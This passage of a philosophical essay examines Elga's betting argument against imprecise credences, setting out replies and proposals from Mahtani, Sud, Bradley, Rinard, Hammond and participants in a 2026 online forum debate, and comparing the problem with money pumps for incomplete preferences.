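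Mahtani doesn't discuss this rule, which seems to meet both of her requirements. But the rule forbids the agent to reject Bet A, because she might not go on to accept Bet B, even though rejecting A and accepting B is the best series by every function that gives H more than 0.6. If the bookmaker offered Bet B first, she would have to accept that one instead. A defender must also say that an ordinary whim about the first bet is irrational, though only when the agent knows that another bet is coming.

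Sud proves that the rule always produces an admissible series when an agent who cares only about money faces a known, finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim. The rule has problems when she has three options at a time. In his example, a game-show contestant chooses one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. The contestant's imprecise credence in H covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and his total winnings in dollars depend on whether H is true.

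| First choice | Then Door 4 (H true / false) | Then Door 5 (H true / false) | Then Door 6 (H true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

Whether or not H is true, Doors 1 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6, Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 1 and 6, and Doors 3 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6. At the second choice, each of the three doors is best according to some credence function in his set. So whichever door he chooses first, he may then complete one of these worse pairs. Sud concludes that a case like this repairs Elga's argument. The planning and sequence proposals can exclude the worse pairs, but only by letting his first choice constrain his second, which is what Elga objects to in Sally's case.

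### Ellsberg's urn again

Bradley raises a different problem for the views of Sud, Moss and Susanna Rinard. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) makes a proposal similar to Roberts's. Bradley uses Ellsberg's urn, with blue marbles in place of the black balls. The agent makes two choices before any marble is drawn. She first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue. She then chooses between a bet on "not blue" and a bet on "not red", both on a second draw after the first marble has been put back.

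People who prefer the known odds choose red and then "not red". No probability function strictly favours both choices, though one that gives blue exactly 1/3 makes each of them a tie. To deal with these ties, Bradley adds a third choice, between the red bet and a blue bet with a slightly larger prize. Someone who firmly prefers known odds still chooses red, and no probability function favours all three of her choices.

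On Rinard's view, this pattern is definitely impermissible. Moss rules out the systematic switching between functions that it would require. Sud's rule requires the agent to choose "not blue" at the second step, because that guarantees an admissible series. Maximin recommends the known odds every time. A defender could call the preference for known odds irrational, but Bradley points out that this preference is one of the motives for imprecise credences.

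His argument also threatens the planning and sequence proposals if the three choices count as one sequence or call for a single plan. Bradley suggests that a defender of the rules he criticises could point out that Elga's bets both depend on H, while the urn bets depend on separate draws. If one draw settled all the urn bets, the improved blue bet together with "not blue" would always pay at least as much as red together with "not red", and more if the marble were blue. With separate draws, neither pair is certain to do better. So a defender of the sequence proposal could forbid only a series that leaves the agent worse off than some other series whatever happens. This rule would forbid rejecting both of Elga's bets but allow the agent to choose the known odds on separate draws. It would still treat Sally's two situations differently.

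## Does the argument show that a coherent agent needs precise credences?

Elga calls his case against imprecise credences a variant of the diachronic Dutch Book argument, in which the bets come at different times. Coherence arguments like this one are meant to show that an agent who violates some formal requirement can end up worse off whatever happens. For such an argument to work, the agent must have had an alternative that would have left her better off however things turned out. There must also be a reason to judge her choices together, since each may have been sensible when she made it. An investor with exact credences may buy a share in the morning, hear bad news at lunch and sell at a loss in the afternoon. She has lost money, but this doesn't make her incoherent, because her evidence changed between the two trades.

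### Sure losses and exploitation

An agent who rejects both of Elga's bets only misses a gain, but a permissive rule can also let her lose money. Suppose, in an example found in neither Elga's paper nor Mahtani's, that her credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and she pays 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. Her expected gain is 29 cents according to the function that gives H 0.8. A minute later she sells the ticket to the bookmaker for 50 cents, because it is worth only 10 cents according to the function that gives H 0.1. The rule permits each trade, but together they lose her a cent whether or not H is true.

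She could lose much more, because the rule also lets her buy at just under 80 cents and sell at just over 10. That would lose her almost 70 cents, the width of her range. The width also limits the gains she can miss. If a ticket on H costs just over 10 cents and a ticket against H costs just over 20, she may refuse both, although buying the pair would earn her almost 70 cents for certain.

It doesn't follow that a bookmaker can exploit her. Once he has sold her the ticket for 51 cents, he owes her $1 if H is true, and he can't count on her selling it back. Suppose his own credence in H is 0.6. He expects to lose 9 cents if she keeps the ticket, and he gains 1 cent if she sells it back. The scheme is therefore worth trying only if he is more than 90% confident that she will sell. If his credence in H is below 0.51, he expects to profit from the first sale alone, but that expected profit depends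 on his own opinion about H.

A bookmaker could exploit the agent more reliably by repeating his offers. Suppose she decides every trade by tossing a coin, and a hundred times he separately offers to sell her a ticket for 60 cents and to buy one from her for 40 cents. He makes 20 cents whenever a purchase and a sale cancel out, so he can expect to make about $10, with less than a 1% chance of an overall loss whether or not H is true. But someone who wavers over a single ticket probably would not keep tossing coins for a hundred rounds. Mahtani makes no claim about exploitation, and the unpredictability she describes would make it harder for a bookmaker to exploit the agent with a single pair of trades.

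### A dilemma for precise credences

Mahtani also asks whether Elga's own view explains why rejecting both bets is irrational. She thinks the answer depends on whether precise credences guarantee stable betting.

Suppose an agent can have a credence of exactly 0.5 in H while her choices waver. Mahtani suggests that this number might be some sort of average of how the agent would bet in various circumstances, that the agent's brain state might fix it, or that it might just be a convenient way to model her. On any of these views, it is fairly easy to believe that rational people have precise credences, but the two-bets case remains unexplained. Each bet has an expected utility of 2.5 at a credence of 0.5, but the agent may still turn both down if her betting can depart from her credence on a whim.

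If precise credences guarantee stable betting, a rational agent will accept at least one bet, as Elga says. But almost everyone wavers over bets on distant weather at a range of prices, so almost everyone would then be irrational. Mahtani finds this conclusion as unappealing as error theories, on which a whole area of ordinary thought is mistaken.

The obvious reply is that Elga's thesis is explicitly about "perfectly rational agents", and orthodox theorists have long accepted that real people fall short of that ideal. Mahtani answers that this doesn't explain why ordinary people still avoid rejecting both bets. Rejecting both is irrational in the everyday sense. If the reason is that rational people have precise credences and so bet stably, then "rational" must have its everyday sense there too, which would make wavering over the rain stupid.

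Elga could resist that last step. Getting two plus two wrong looks more stupid than slipping up in a long division, although both break the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, he could say that throwing away $5 and wavering over the rain violate the same standard, but only the first violation is obvious enough to call stupid. This seems a reasonable answer to the charge of mass stupidity. However, the first mistake is obvious because two tickets cost $20 and are certain to pay $25. Anyone can see that without having a credence in H, so a defender of imprecise credences can explain people's good sense in the same way.

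Precision isn't enough to secure the $5 either. In an online discussion of Elga's paper in July 2026, Jim Buhler asked why someone should adopt one precise credence when another is no less appropriate, and Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several. An agent might have a credence of 0.7 in H when the bookmaker offers Bet A and 0.3 when he offers Bet B. Each bet then has an expected utility of −2.5 when she considers it, so she rejects both. Elga excludes this case by stipulating that her opinion doesn't change between the bets. That is fair, but it means that the agent needs constancy as well as precision, and the demand for precise credences doesn't itself explain why she shouldn't switch on a whim between two that her evidence supports equally well.

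### Coherence within a scenario

In *The Dispositional Account of Credence* (2020), Mahtani develops a view that allows agents to choose on a whim but still counts some combinations of choices as irrational. She represents an agent's credal state with a set of sets of credence functions, rather than a single set. Each inner set corresponds to a "scenario", a choice or series of choices that the agent might face. It contains every credence function that fits what the agent would do in that scenario. Some of these functions break the laws of probability, but an agent is rational if each inner set contains at least one that obeys them.

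A person who has to name a betting rate for the claim that a neighbour has a tin of sardines might name 0.4 in one scenario and 0.6 in another. No single probability function fits both answers, but she is rational because each answer fits some probability function. If she names 0.4 for sardines and 0.5 for no sardines in a single scenario, she is irrational, because no probability function fits two rates that don't add up to 1. Someone could buy a ticket on each outcome from her for 90 cents in total, and one of the tickets would pay $1.

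The account implies, as Elga holds, that rejecting both bets is irrational if the two refusals belong to one scenario. Rejecting Bet A fits only functions that give H a probability of at least 0.6, and rejecting Bet B fits only functions that give H at most 0.4, so no function fits both refusals.

It also helps with dilation, the problem that led maximin to recommend paying for ignorance. In that case, learning whether a fair coin "matched" an unrelated claim U spread the agent's credence in heads over a wide range. Mahtani discusses a similar case from Roger White and argues that this spread need not happen. After learning of the match, the agent can name 0.5 for heads every time, and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for U when she has to bet only on U. If she has to bet on both in one scenario, she names 0.5 for both. She is then coherent in every scenario and still values a $100 ticket on heads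 at $50, so she has no reason to pay to stay ignorant.

Much now depends on where one scenario ends and the next begins. If the agent named 0.4 and then 0.6 for sardines within one scenario, someone could buy a ticket from her for 40 cents and sell it back for 60, but she does nothing wrong if she gives those answers in different scenarios. Mahtani says that the choices in a scenario must share the same evidence, preferences and powers of reasoning, but that this isn't sufficient, because an agent may start afresh if the bookmaker cancels her first bet. Choices clearly belong to one scenario if they also come in quick succession, the agent knows beforehand exactly what they will be and in what order, and their outcomes matter to her and add up. In doubtful cases, Mahtani thinks our judgements about what is rationally permissible should guide us.

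That last piece of advice looks circular. A rational agent has to be coherent within a scenario, but we find out whether some choices form a scenario by asking whether a rational agent would have to make them cohere. Mahtani replies that she isn't trying to reduce rationality to anything else, and that the standard imprecise view needs the same notion to handle sequences of choices. Both points are fair, but neither helps someone who doesn't know whether two of her choices belong to the same scenario.

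The clear cases are more useful, because Mahtani's conditions cover Elga's two bets without our first having to assume that rejecting both is irrational. But they lack a rationale. The natural one is that an agent who knows which bets are coming, and whose winnings add up, can see in advance that a certain series of choices would leave her worse off whatever happens. That would justify only a weaker requirement than Mahtani's, because the choices that favour known odds in Ellsberg's urn, with a separate draw for each bet, fit no single probability function but aren't certain to do worse than the alternatives.

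### The 2026 debate

Buhler's question came up after Vasco Grilo posted a link to Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo thinks credences should be precise, so he isn't troubled by an argument, based on imprecise credences, that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

Evan LaForge replied that an agent who knows about both bets is choosing among four options: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Taking both beats taking neither, so she should rule out taking neither. LaForge conceded that this is close to the sequence proposal. To the worry that she might choose B alone, reject A and then reject B as well, he answered that a rational person doesn't change her mind without new information. Mahtani's case of the cancelled bets is meant to show that sensible people do change their minds without new information. LaForge would need to explain why they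 may do so in that case but not in this one.

Michael St Jules suggested that the agent accept Bet A to be safe. If she rejects it, she might end up with neither bet, which can't happen if she accepts it. Nothing in her credences clearly favours rejecting it, so this small advantage decides the matter. Under Sud's forward-looking rule, she should also accept Bet A, and neither proposal requires her to predict what she will do about Bet B. Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to make Bet A optional. St Jules answered that they do when it is the only bet on offer, which isn't the case Elga describes.

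DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, proposes that the agent bind herself in advance to accept Bet B if she rejects Bet A. She then has no choice left to make when Bet B arrives, so Elga's complaint about Sally's two situations doesn't apply. Grilo replies that someone who can't make such a commitment, or who dislikes what it involves, still has a reason to give up imprecise credences. This seriously limits the proposal, since nothing in Elga's description gives the agent a way to bind herself. DiGiovanni suggests that she could instead adopt the principle of resolute choice, on which she sticks to her plan. But an agent who is resolute without being bound still has to decide about Bet B when it comes, so Elga's complaint applies again.

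Having to bind oneself may not be a sign of irrationality, since St Jules points to a well-known case in which even an agent with precise credences needs to do it. A selfish traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take her to town only if she expects to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Paying won't benefit her once she is in town, so she does better if she can commit herself beforehand, however precise her credences are. DiGiovanni adds that Elga's remedy also involves some forcing, since a person who thinks her evidence supports only a range of credences has to override that judgement to adopt a single number.

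In the discussion under DiGiovanni's post, Grilo replied to St Jules with a more general reason for wanting precise credences, a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. The theorem concerns decision trees, which set out an agent's choices and the chance events around them in order. Hammond assumes that the agent has some way of choosing in every such tree. He also requires that the results she may end up with depend only on which results are available, not on the order of the choices, and that she treat the later part of a tree just as she would if the tree had started there. He derives a complete ranking of her options from these conditions.

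A permissive rule breaks Hammond's conditions in the two-bets case. If the bookmaker offered all four combinations at once, the agent could choose Bet B alone but couldn't choose neither. Since the order mustn't matter, she may also reject Bet A first and then accept Bet B. But once she has rejected A, she must treat B as she would if it were the only bet, so she may refuse it. She then has neither, which the condition about order forbids. The sequence and planning proposals avoid this result by letting her earlier choice affect what she may do later. Sud's rule avoids it by letting the order matter, since she can't end up with B alone when A comes first. The theorem shows that a defender of imprecise credences can't hold all of its conditions together, but she may well find one of them less obvious than the claim that she has no exact credence about the rain.

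In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton gives the example of a friend who, when asked about the chance of rain tomorrow, thinks for a moment and answers "0.50496847". Clifton expects most readers to find this silly, and concludes that they already accept some imprecision and that the only remaining question is how much a given case calls for. One commenter objected that precise credences are a standard for ideal reasoners, which people can only approximate. Another said the answer is silly because the extra digits suggest that new evidence would hardly change the estimate, not because it is wrong to give a single number.

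Clifton dismisses arguments of principle too quickly, because Elga's argument applies to any range, however narrow. But if the friend's credence runs only from 0.4995 to 0.5005, a permissive rule lets the friend forgo at most about a tenth of a cent on a pair of $1 tickets. It is hard to believe that anyone must have credences about the weather that are precise to eight digits to avoid forgoing that amount, which supports Clifton's view that the width of the range is what matters in practice.

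### Goods that cannot be ranked

DiGiovanni also remarks that money-pump arguments for completeness have a very similar structure to Elga's. Completeness is the requirement that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Many people violate it. Suppose someone can't rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea. Adding free breakfast would certainly improve the mountain week, but she still couldn't rank the two, so she isn't exactly indifferent between the original options. She has booked the mountain week with breakfast. She swaps it for the week by the sea, and then swaps that for the mountain week without breakfast. Each swap seems permissible, but after both she has lost the breakfast and gained nothing.

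If Elga's reasoning shows that credences must be precise, similar reasoning seems to show that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of holidays. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that people with incomplete preferences are irrational under standard theory, although such preferences are very common in ordinary life. They take this as a reason to revise the theory. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, treats imprecise credences and incomplete preferences as parts of one problem, since theorists use a set of functions to represent an agent's opinions in the first case and her values in the second.

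Elga's argument needs only two choices that seem optional on their own and that together leave the agent worse off than she had to be. It doesn't depend on the fact that his agent, unlike the holidaymaker, cares only about money and can rank every possible outcome. A supporter of Elga could accept the comparison with the holidaymaker and say that rational people can rank all their options, which Hammond's theorem implies anyway. The holidaymaker would then be irrational, like the people who waver about the rain. Anyone who thinks that she is perfectly sensible has a good reason to suspect Elga's argument as well, but they still have to explain why she shouldn't make both swaps.
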